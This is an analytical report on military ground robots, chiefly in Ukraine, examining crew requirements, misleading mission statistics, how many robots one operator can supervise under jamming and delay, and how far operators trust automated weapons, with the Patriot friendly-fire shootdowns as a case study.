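This fits with the good results in Brave1's trials, because a robot can finish a 10-kilometre course once and still fail after a week of mud and heavy loads. Units also rebuild the robots before using them. Eugene's company takes about a week to adapt each new one, and a technology officer in the Azov Corps said that basically every model needs changes. The factory version used in a test may therefore be rather different from the robot that goes to the front.

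### How many people one robot needs

The supply run that CEPA describes needed about five people for one robot, not counting the engineers who prepared it. One soldier took the robot towards the front in a van, with a shotgun for defence against drones. Another person drove the robot by remote control, a third navigated and a fourth oversaw the mission. Russian jamming often blocks GPS, so the crew steered by trees, towers and roads in the video from a small aerial drone, which needs its own pilot.

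Repairing the robots also takes people. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people in their unmanned systems battalions, according to the Modern War Institute, although each workshop serves many machines.

The Termit's 18 trips averaged nearly five hours each. A driver and a navigator worked throughout, so an average trip took about ten hours of labour, not counting the drone pilot's time. If the robot carries 200 kilograms, it replaces ten soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each through an area where drones attack anything that moves. Its main benefit is reducing soldiers' exposure to danger, though it also saves labour.

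Some of that danger returns when a robot gets stuck. In the 33rd Mechanized Brigade, soldiers walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to recover one. Eugene's unit has reduced this risk by welding a hook to a Termit robot. After several attempts, the crew used it to drag a stranded robot home. This method can work if the ground and the communication links allow it.

### Captured positions

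In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war, according to Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026). The attack took place in the Kharkiv region in July 2025.

Small remotely driven robots, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives, approached a Russian-held trench that Ukrainian infantry had lost soldiers trying to storm. An aerial drone bombed it first. One robot then drove in and exploded while the others waited. The Russians held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender, and two of them walked to the Ukrainian lines. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) quotes the 3rd Assault Brigade's own account, in which aerial drones led the prisoners away. It is unclear how far the operators were from the trench.

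The robots spared the infantry an assault, but people drove every vehicle, and aircraft were essential at the beginning and end of the attack. A robot also cannot occupy a trench for long. Deccan Herald notes that soldiers must still move in after such an attack to hold the ground, or at least to change batteries.

In an attack in Kupiansk in late February 2026, the operators of the ground robots and aerial drones were much farther away, in a city far from the front, and used relays for the video and commands. Russian troops had occupied a school and hung nets over the windows to keep out aerial drones. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach of the Khartiia Corps sent the robots at night in a snowstorm, which hid them from Russian drones. One fired rockets to drive the defenders from the windows, and two others exploded in or near the building, which collapsed. Kopach said that at least nine soldiers were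 inside and that an aerial drone killed the one who crawled out.

An NC13 source told the news agency AFP that the company had carried out more than 100 robot attacks, according to South China Morning Post's *Ukraine robot combat unit says it launched over 100 attacks*. That figure counts attacks launched, so it does not show how many positions were taken. In a much larger attack in autumn 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe thinks the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands. That is a reasonable argument about replacing losses, but building more robots does not make each one more reliable.

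### The 45-day defence

The longest reported defence by a ground robot lasted 45 days in 2025, when a Droid TW 12.7 armed with a heavy machine gun covered a contested road junction for Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) reports that aerial drones watched the area continuously, detected Russian movement and passed target data to the robot's remote operator.

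The robot also needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. That is about 22 service stops in 45 days. A corps officer said only the robot was present at the position, but people had to load and repair it somewhere, and it is unclear how far they or the robot traveled each time.

This is good evidence that a remotely operated gun can help to hold a position for weeks if aircraft find the targets and a crew keeps the weapon working. It is much weaker evidence about combat strength, because the result also depended on how often and how hard the Russians attacked. Euromaidan Press' *Some Ukrainian bomber drones aren’t carrying bombs anymore. They’re carrying robots* (2026) describes another encounter, in which a robot on a night-time combat trial met a Russian armoured transport on the same road. The robot's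 operators hit the transport repeatedly with a heavy machine gun, but it drove past and escaped.

### Russian robots in Syria and Ukraine

Russia had early trouble with remote control when it tried the Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles, in Syria. Andrei Anisimov of a Russian defence ministry research institute described the results at a conference in 2018. Operators lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, the control link worked over only 300 to 500 metres, a fraction of the advertised range. The cannon was unreliable, and the robot could not fire accurately while moving.

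Those counts are more informative than a list of successful missions, though calculating a failure rate would also require the hours driven. They come from an early, heavy vehicle that depended on a direct radio link, so they are a poor guide to the reliability of a small Ukrainian robot with several links and a drone overhead.

Russia mostly uses its later robots for haulage as well. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented models, of which at least 20 have confirmed combat use. Russia attacked with robots in early 2024, but they performed poorly, according to the article that Charter97 reposted.

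Ukraine publishes two different counts of Russian ground robot losses. The General Staff's tally of robots destroyed since 2022 stood at 1,306 when it first appeared in May 2026, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger* reports, and at 3,213 on 23 November. Ukraine also says it hit more than 4,000 in 2026 alone (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The gap may partly reflect the difference between robots destroyed and robots hit. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's September announcement, *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026), counts robots struck, including those knocked out. A crew may repair such a robot and a drone may then hit it again, so some robots could be counted more than once.

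Neither count gives a failure rate, because Russia's total number of missions is unknown. Losses would rise if Russia simply used more robots. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s “Raid” Brigade Destroys Russian Combat Robots Before They Reach the Front* describes Ukrainian drones destroying some of the machines before they could start a mission.

### Why mission counts mislead

Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Ukraine logs each successful ground-robot mission and awards the unit points to spend on equipment. The military may also keep records of failures, but the monthly totals cover completed missions, so they can't be used on their own to work out how often the robots fail.

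| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Missions attempted | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Missions completed | 800 | 1,000 |
| Missions failed | 200 | 1,500 |
| Success rate | 80% | 40% |

In the second month, the robots' success rate halves and their failures rise more than sevenfold. But if the army publishes only completed missions, the robots appear to have improved, because they completed 25 percent more.

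Ukraine's published count of successful ground robot missions grew 4.2-fold between January and November. This is strong evidence that the robots do a great deal of useful work, because the loads and casualties counted did reach their destinations. But the count leaves out failed missions, so the success rate could have risen, held steady or fallen. Brave1's checks can catch a unit that invents a delivery, but they cannot add the missing failures to the total.

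The points system may also encourage units to choose easier runs. Even without points, sensible crews pick tasks and conditions that suit the robot. Eugene's company called off an evacuation one night and completed it the next. A postponed mission does not appear as a failure, although the casualty waits another day. Eugene said the average wait is a week and that some wounded soldiers have died before anyone could collect them.

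The record is an even poorer guide to autonomy. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told reporters in February 2026 that ground robots still needed constant attention because reliable self-driving was so difficult. The head of Ark Robotics, whom Bidochko cites, estimates that no more than 1 percent of the technological systems in combat are truly autonomous. Remote drivers keep many missions going by spotting a crater, recognising a landmark or waiting for a link to return, and their success doesn't show that software could do the same. Better driving software might also avoid some of the recorded failures. For example, a robot that could drive itself might have kept moving when Starlink dropped out every five metres.

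## How many robots can one person supervise, and how closely?

In a US trial, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 robots, some of them simulated. In a US Army gunnery trial, each armed robot needed two soldiers to drive it and fire its weapon. The difference depends mainly on how long a robot can work without help and how long each intervention takes. Interference reduces the time a robot can work alone and makes interventions take longer.

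### What an intervention costs

In supervisory control, a person gives a machine tasks and limits, watches its progress and steps in when necessary. Someone in charge of several robots has to divide attention among them. When one gets into trouble, the supervisor can prevent harm only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

where t(act) includes the time a command takes to reach the robot, and t(harm) is the time between the first sign of trouble and the damage.

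Suppose a supply robot moving at 4 kilometres an hour is 10 metres, or 9 seconds, from a ditch when the ditch appears on the screen. The supervisor is looking at another robot and takes 6 seconds to notice, 5 to understand the scene, 3 to decide and 2 to get a stop command through. The total is 16 seconds, by which time the robot is in the ditch. An alarm that cuts the noticing time to 1 second reduces the total to 11, which is still too slow. If the robot stops by itself when it is unsure of the ground, the supervisor's delay only holds the robot up, unless an enemy drone finds it before the supervisor responds.

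The 5-second figure for understanding the scene comes from *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones. In its preliminary tests, taking manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS added an average of 33 seconds. Each drone needed some kind of attention about every 263 seconds.

Choosing which robot to help also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, discuss an automatic alarm that directs the operator to the robot making the least progress. If that robot has a broken wheel, the alarm will keep pointing to it when the operator ought to abandon it. Jamming could cause the same problem if the alarm keeps pointing to a robot that nobody can reach.

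### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich estimate it as

FO = NT / IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and IT is how long each intervention takes. After helping one robot, the operator has time to help NT/IT others before the first one needs help again.

If NT is 60 seconds and IT is 20, one person can handle four robots. If smoke and a weak satellite signal make each robot need help after 20 seconds, and poor video and lost commands stretch each intervention to 40, fan-out falls to 1.5. The table shows what happens if the operator still has four robots and helps them in turn.

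| | Good conditions | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time per intervention | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Fan-out | 4 | 1.5 |
| Time to help all four robots once | 80 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Time each robot spends waiting for help | None | 100 of every 160 seconds |

A unit that plans its staffing for good conditions will therefore have idle robots when the enemy interferes, probably in places where standing still is dangerous.

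Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, can be low even without an enemy. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a search-and-rescue experiment in which fan-out was 1.66 for a robot without planning software and 2.30 for one with it, so even with the software one person could manage only about two robots.

The formula uses averages, so it is a poor guide to what happens when several robots fail at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots doing its most demanding task would keep a shared operator busy only 31 percent of the time, but warns that a low average does not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. Each robot therefore needs help about 3 percent of the time, and if they fail independently, two or more need help at once about 4 percent of the time. But a jammer can cut off all of them together. If it cuts off four robots and each intervention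 takes 40 seconds, the last robot waits two minutes for the operator.

The formula also treats the time per intervention as fixed, although more robots give the operator more to remember and more to choose from. Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds but its operator checks it after 20, fan-out in the first example drops from four to two. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated the number of robots people could handle.

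For weapons, a larger omission is that fan-out accounts for lost productivity but not for harm. A supply robot that waits two minutes for its operator delivers late, but an armed robot can do irreversible harm before the operator gets to it.

### Driving with a delayed picture

Remote driving needs almost constant attention, so fan-out (the number of robots one person can control) is close to one. A delayed picture makes even one robot hard to control. At 30 kilometres an hour, a robot has moved 1.9 metres by the time the driver sees a picture delayed by 225 milliseconds. The driver corrects an error that has already changed, overshoots and has to correct again.

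*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) reports 180 simulated runs of a remotely driven car at 30 kilometres an hour. With a video delay of 150 milliseconds, the car completed every route. At 225 milliseconds, it completed fewer than half, and delaying the steering commands as well worsened performance further.

The driver in those runs was a program with fixed settings, so the exact threshold doesn't apply to a soldier, who would probably slow down. At 4 kilometres an hour, a robot travels 25 centimetres in the same 225 milliseconds, a distance a careful driver can usually tolerate. But Khalil and Kwon kept each delay constant and excluded lost data. Jamming can cause both varying delay and lost data, so real interference could be harder to handle than a constant delay of the same average length.

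Predicting a vehicle's current position and heading can recover some of the driving performance lost to delay. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues had 19 people drive a simulated military truck around an 810-metre track. Software used the delayed data to estimate where the truck was and which way it was facing, and showed the driver the view from there. With this prediction, drivers finished faster, stayed closer to the centre of the track and steered less than with an uncorrected delay. Varying the delay made no significant difference.

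The simulator could draw a perfect view from any predicted position. But a real robot has no camera at the place it is about to reach, so its software would have to reshape an earlier image. Prediction also needs recent data, so it cannot replace a link that jamming has cut.

Low frame rates have a similar effect to delay. A new picture arrives every 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second, the rate Zheng and colleagues used, and every 200 milliseconds at 5 frames a second. At that lower rate, if transmission takes another 100 milliseconds, the picture on the screen is between 100 and 300 milliseconds old. That range includes the delay at which the simulated car began to fail. Neither experiment varied the frame rate, so this is a calculation, not a measurement.

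In *Evaluating mobility vs. latency in unmanned ground vehicles*, Gorsich, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018) combined results from human drivers using three types of vehicle on three courses, with delays of up to 1 second. They derived formulas linking delay to average speed and lane-keeping error, partly as a benchmark for self-driving robots. This benchmark is useful to an army because a robot that drives itself poorly may still do better than a good human driver on a bad link.

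### Two soldiers for each US Army robot

The US Army used three soldiers per robot when it tested four armed prototypes, called robotic combat vehicles, at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight soldiers drove the robots and fired their weapons, and four more crewed the two modified Bradley armoured vehicles that carried the operators, according to *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022).

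According to Breaking Defense (2020), the full platoon also included two ordinary Bradleys carrying half a dozen scouts, who searched buildings and ground that the vehicles could not enter. The platoon spent two weeks training, one firing live ammunition and then two manoeuvring through mountains, desert and a mock town.

On the firing range, crews reached the qualifying score of 70 in 23 of the 28 engagements with published scores. Four of the five failures came from the least experienced crew, which was slow to identify targets and then to destroy them. Its gunner had only one robot to attend to, so giving an operator a single robot does not guarantee a quick response.

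Soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training. The robots' self-driving mode had technical faults and a low speed limit, so the crews had little reason to use it. Brewer and colleagues describe no jamming, spoofing or deliberate smoke. These scores therefore come from close supervision under favourable conditions.

The Army repeated the experiment at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022. The U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* quotes the official in charge of requirements as saying the exercise was "designed to expose the vulnerabilities" of the prototypes. Harsh terrain and weather test a robot's sensors and running gear, but they are a poor test of how it handles an opponent's jamming.

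The Army wants fewer people per robot. An official quoted by DefenseScoop said the immediate question was whether one operator could control two. If that person also aimed the weapons, the number of robots per operator would be four times as high as at Fort Carson, and about ten times as high as on the Ukrainian supply run, which took about five people for one robot.

### One commander and a hundred robots

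The robots in DARPA's OFFSET programme did much more by themselves. In its final trial, in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset gave orders such as to search the outside of a building. Software chose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

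The swarm contained few ground robots. On the day distinguished visitors watched, the commander had 91 real vehicles: 81 aerial drones and 10 ground robots. The team added 30 simulated vehicles, which brought the total above 100. A later session had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, including 30 ground robots, but it used two commanders.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and software turned the readings into a workload score every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable scores across 12 sessions, 377 (about 3 percent) counted as overload. The share was 16 percent during the 35 minutes when the visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

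Those percentages are less reliable than they look. The headset could not hold an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed estimate for visual workload, which is probably a large part of the job. The overload threshold came from earlier work on supervising a single simulated aircraft. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The trial is strong evidence that an expert can direct a large swarm, but weak evidence about how well an ordinary soldier could do so after a few weeks' training.

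The mobile network connecting the vehicles failed repeatedly, though Adams and colleagues describe no deliberate jamming. The longest period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while a commander was struggling with those failures and trying to issue orders to simulated vehicles. At another point, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. The team kept assigning tasks, though a commander said afterwards, "We were flying blind."

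Even with a working network, the commander mostly followed icons on a map. The team had dropped live video outdoors because the images were poor and the network lacked capacity. The commander could see that a robot was searching a building, but usually could not look through its camera to check what it had found. Printed codes stood in for enemies and civilians, which made recognition far easier than it would be in a real town.

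This loss of detail is hard to avoid when a person commands robots in groups. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which commanding groups let people handle more robots but made individual robots harder to observe and direct. When the OFFSET commanders had to go back to selecting vehicles one at a time, one felt "red lined" and both found the work much more demanding.

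A sudden change in the number of robots can add to the operator's workload. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked them which colour of drone had disappeared. Jumps of eight or more drones reduced accuracy. Workload tended to stay elevated after a small decrease in the number of drones, so losing a few robots may not immediately relieve the operator. The experiment is only a rough guide to a military control station because software could do much of this monitoring and the volunteers faced no interference.

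Counting only the commander also leaves out the people who supported them. At Fort Campbell, spotters watched for accidents and others changed the drones' batteries. Another OFFSET team, which describes its work in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the job into five roles, including an engineer who monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. Under jamming, that engineer might be busier than the commander.

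### A veto or limits set in advance

A person directing 100 armed robots could not examine every target. One answer is to give the person a veto, so that a robot announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the person stops it. The objection is that a veto does not give the person control if they lack the time or information to decide whether to use it.

Suppose a robot shows its operator a target for 8 seconds before firing. The picture takes 1 second to arrive and a stop command takes 1 second to travel back, which leaves 6 seconds. If the operator needs 5 seconds to understand the scene, they have 1 second left to decide. An operator in the middle of a 20-second intervention with another robot may not look at the target at all, even though the shot formally counts as supervised by a human.

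A robot that must wait for approval avoids part of this problem because it will not fire if jamming cuts the link, whereas a robot that fires unless vetoed will. The drawback is that jamming also leaves the robot unable to fire when its supervisor wants it to.

The reply to this objection is that people can exercise control beforehand, by limiting the area, duration and type of target within which the robot may act. US Department of Defense policy allows for this because it does not require constant control. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, recommends a similar division of labour for teams of aircraft, in which people set the intent and constraints, handle exceptions and authorise actions. It cites DARPA's CODE programme, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. This evidence comes from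 aircraft, and a ground robot without a communications link has much more difficulty just moving.

Short time limits can replace some supervision. If friendly soldiers or civilians enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours, the probability that someone arrives during a mission of T hours is

P = 1 − e^(−T/10)

This is 18 percent for a two-hour mission and 2.5 percent for a 15-minute one. The commander's original judgment about who is in the area is therefore more likely to hold for the shorter mission, but the robot will have less time to find anything.

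Each form of control needs something different from the robot.

| Form of control | What the robot needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A link in both directions, a clear picture and a long enough pause before firing | Jamming, poor video, a busy operator |
| Approval of each target | The same link and picture, and a weapon that stays locked if no answer comes | A misleading picture; jamming also disarms the robot |
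| Limited area | A reliable position, and a way to calculate where its shots will land | Spoofing, errors in the map |
| Limited duration | Its own clock, because spoofing can falsify satellite time | Changes before the time runs out |
| Limited target type | Recognition that can reject decoys, civilians and friendly vehicles | Disguise, smoke, unfamiliar objects |

The time limit is the easiest to enforce because even a cheap clock drifts by only a second or two a day. The target limit is the hardest because it depends on recognition software.

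Limits set in advance also cannot cover everything that might happen. When Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender to Ukrainian robots, people were controlling the robots and could respond. An autonomous robot ordered to attack enemy soldiers in that trench for the next half hour might not have recognised the surrender. It could then have killed people protected by the laws of war while staying within its limits on area, time and target type.

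How closely a person supervises an armed robot should depend on its target. Setting limits in advance is reasonable for a turret that shoots at small drones for 15 minutes in an area without friendly aircraft, because the operator may have no time to judge each drone and a mistake will usually destroy a machine rather than kill someone. For a weapon aimed at people, it is safer to require an operator's approval at the moment of firing and to lock the weapon if no answer arrives. Jamming could then disarm the robot, but an army that let it fire without approval would have to rely on the robot's software to recognise a surrender.

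## Do operators trust the machine as much as it deserves?

Operators often rely on a machine that is wrong or ignore one that is right. The best evidence comes from air-defence crews, cadets and civilians. Researchers know much less about soldiers who supervise ground robots, partly because the US Army is still developing a questionnaire to measure their trust.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds this is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

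Reliance is how a person acts on their trust in the machine. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call excessive reliance on automation misuse, and they call rejecting automation that would have helped disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that its automated navigation system had failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), observes that operators often make both errors.

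An operator's trust in a machine can be right on average but wrong in particular conditions. Lee and See use the term resolution for how well trust follows changes in a machine's capability. The French navigation software described earlier did far worse in high grass than among trees and rocks, so an operator who trusted it almost as much in the grass would have poor resolution.

Trust also needs to be specific to each function. A soldier may have good reason to trust a robot's steering but not its target recognition.

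### Why measures of trust disagree

Researchers measure trust in three main ways, and each one also picks up other things.

| Measure | What it records | What else can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Operators' stated opinions of the machine | Unclear wording, or answers given in calm conditions |
| Reliance behaviour | Whether operators accept advice, leave the automation on or take over | Workload, orders, lack of time, confidence in their own skill |
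| Physiology | Heart rate, sweating, eye movements | Fear, heat, exertion, a difficult task |

Lee and See point out that operators may trust automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Conversely, a gunner who distrusts the software may accept its target because there is no time to check it. The Fort Carson crews' reluctance to use a slow and faulty self-driving mode is weak evidence of how much they would have trusted a better one.

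Physiological readings are the hardest to interpret. A racing heart could mean an operator is worried about the robot or about incoming artillery. Eye tracking can show how often someone checks the robot's screen, but an operator may look away because they trust the robot or because they are busy.

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the US Army's attempt to measure soldiers' trust in armed robots and drones. Researchers collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events ranging from a tabletop wargame to live firing. Some used a four-legged ground robot with a gun. The researchers also followed units for a month with body cameras and audio recorders.

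Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote their own trust questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from studies of civilians or of young military personnel with little operational experience. It asked soldiers to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers then used statistics to group questions whose answers rose and fell together. Three of the four groups made sense: whether the machine follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth did not, because questions that expressed trust counted negatively. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and they attributed some of the problem to questions that asked two things at once.

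The live-fire exercise was meant to let soldiers experience failure. Three groups of soldiers used armed drones, which performed better for some groups than for others, and the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six operators could align the gun's sights and finish a practice round. Mezzacappa and colleagues had not finished analysing the data and give no figures for how the failures changed the soldiers' trust.

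Earlier civilian research suggests that people may overreact when an AI system fails. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites findings that distrust grows after a failure, even if the system is normally highly reliable. If a robot has completed 19 of 20 trips and fails on the next one, its success rate drops only from 95 to 90 percent, so an operator who stops using it has probably overreacted. But if the failure reveals a new condition, such as on the robot's first trip through tall grass, its earlier successes are little help in predicting how the next trip will go.

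### Experiments with civilians, cadets and officers

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They wanted to measure automation bias (relying on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies) and the opposite error, algorithm aversion. The participants were members of the public, not a military sample.

Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. The participant then saw an answer from an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could switch to it. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

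People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. This pattern fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. These rates don't measure error, though, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. AI background is also a poor way to predict how a particular soldier will behave, because the statistical models explained at most about 2 percent of the variation in people's choices.

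In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

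The gap is large and encouraging. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, but they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

The cadets' average trust in AI on the questionnaire was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the civilians' was 0.59, so these scores would not have predicted the gap between the two groups. Trust scores also did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

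Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, which should give about 520 trials with advice. The published count covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet had nothing to change. If so, the figure does not measure how often people rejected useful advice.

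The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when its testing was described as unfinished. The civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Soldiers who have learned to respect test results could be especially easy to mislead if their robot was never tested in smoke.

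The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. These errors may be the more common danger for a ground robot's supervisor, since a robot with a false position or a blinded camera may raise no alarm.

Surveys of officers measure opinions about hypothetical systems. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He randomly varied the features of the systems described to measure how much each feature mattered to the officers. Their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight factors. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that service members' trust in AI partners depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation, and that they doubted the merits of fighting alongside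 machines.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. An army therefore cannot treat a commander's decision to send a robot forward as evidence of trust, because the commander may think that sending a soldier would be worse.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented field case of misplaced reliance is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its crews had much the same task as the supervisor of an armed ground robot. They had to decide from a screen whether the software had identified a target correctly, and intervene if it had not. Patriot crews, however, may have only seconds to judge a target.

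Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely. Hawley says crews were at first instructed not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for closer human control, and after the war the Army was overconfident in the automatic mode.

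Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery fired in self-defence and killed both crew members, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The aircraft's friend-or-foe identification equipment had failed, although it seemed normal to the crew. FlightGlobal (2004) lists Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as other key factors.

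After that, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Crews left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

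The crews had some reason to trust Patriot. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Yet two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts hit friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate can make a weapon dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

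The Army had also taught its crews to trust the system too much. The Defense Science Board found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The general in charge of air defence artillery complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

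After the second shootdown, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since such missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission first.

Distrust has also killed people. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

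### What an alarm is worth

An operator who hears that a robot detects 95 percent of targets may assume that 95 percent of its alarms are right. The real share depends on how rare targets are:

share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the proportion of objects that are targets, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose the robot examines 1,000 objects, 20 of which are targets. In clear air, it detects 95 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of the other objects. In smoke, those rates are 80 and 15 percent. Suppose also, for the table, that a person needs 10 seconds to check each alarm.

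| | Clear air | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 19 | 16 |
| False alarms | 49 | 147 |
| Total alarms | 68 | 163 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 28% | 10% |
| Targets missed | 1 | 4 |
| Time to check every alarm | 11 minutes | 27 minutes |

An operator who accepts every alarm in clear air will be wrong about seven times in ten. If the operator keeps doing so in smoke, that rises to nine times in ten.

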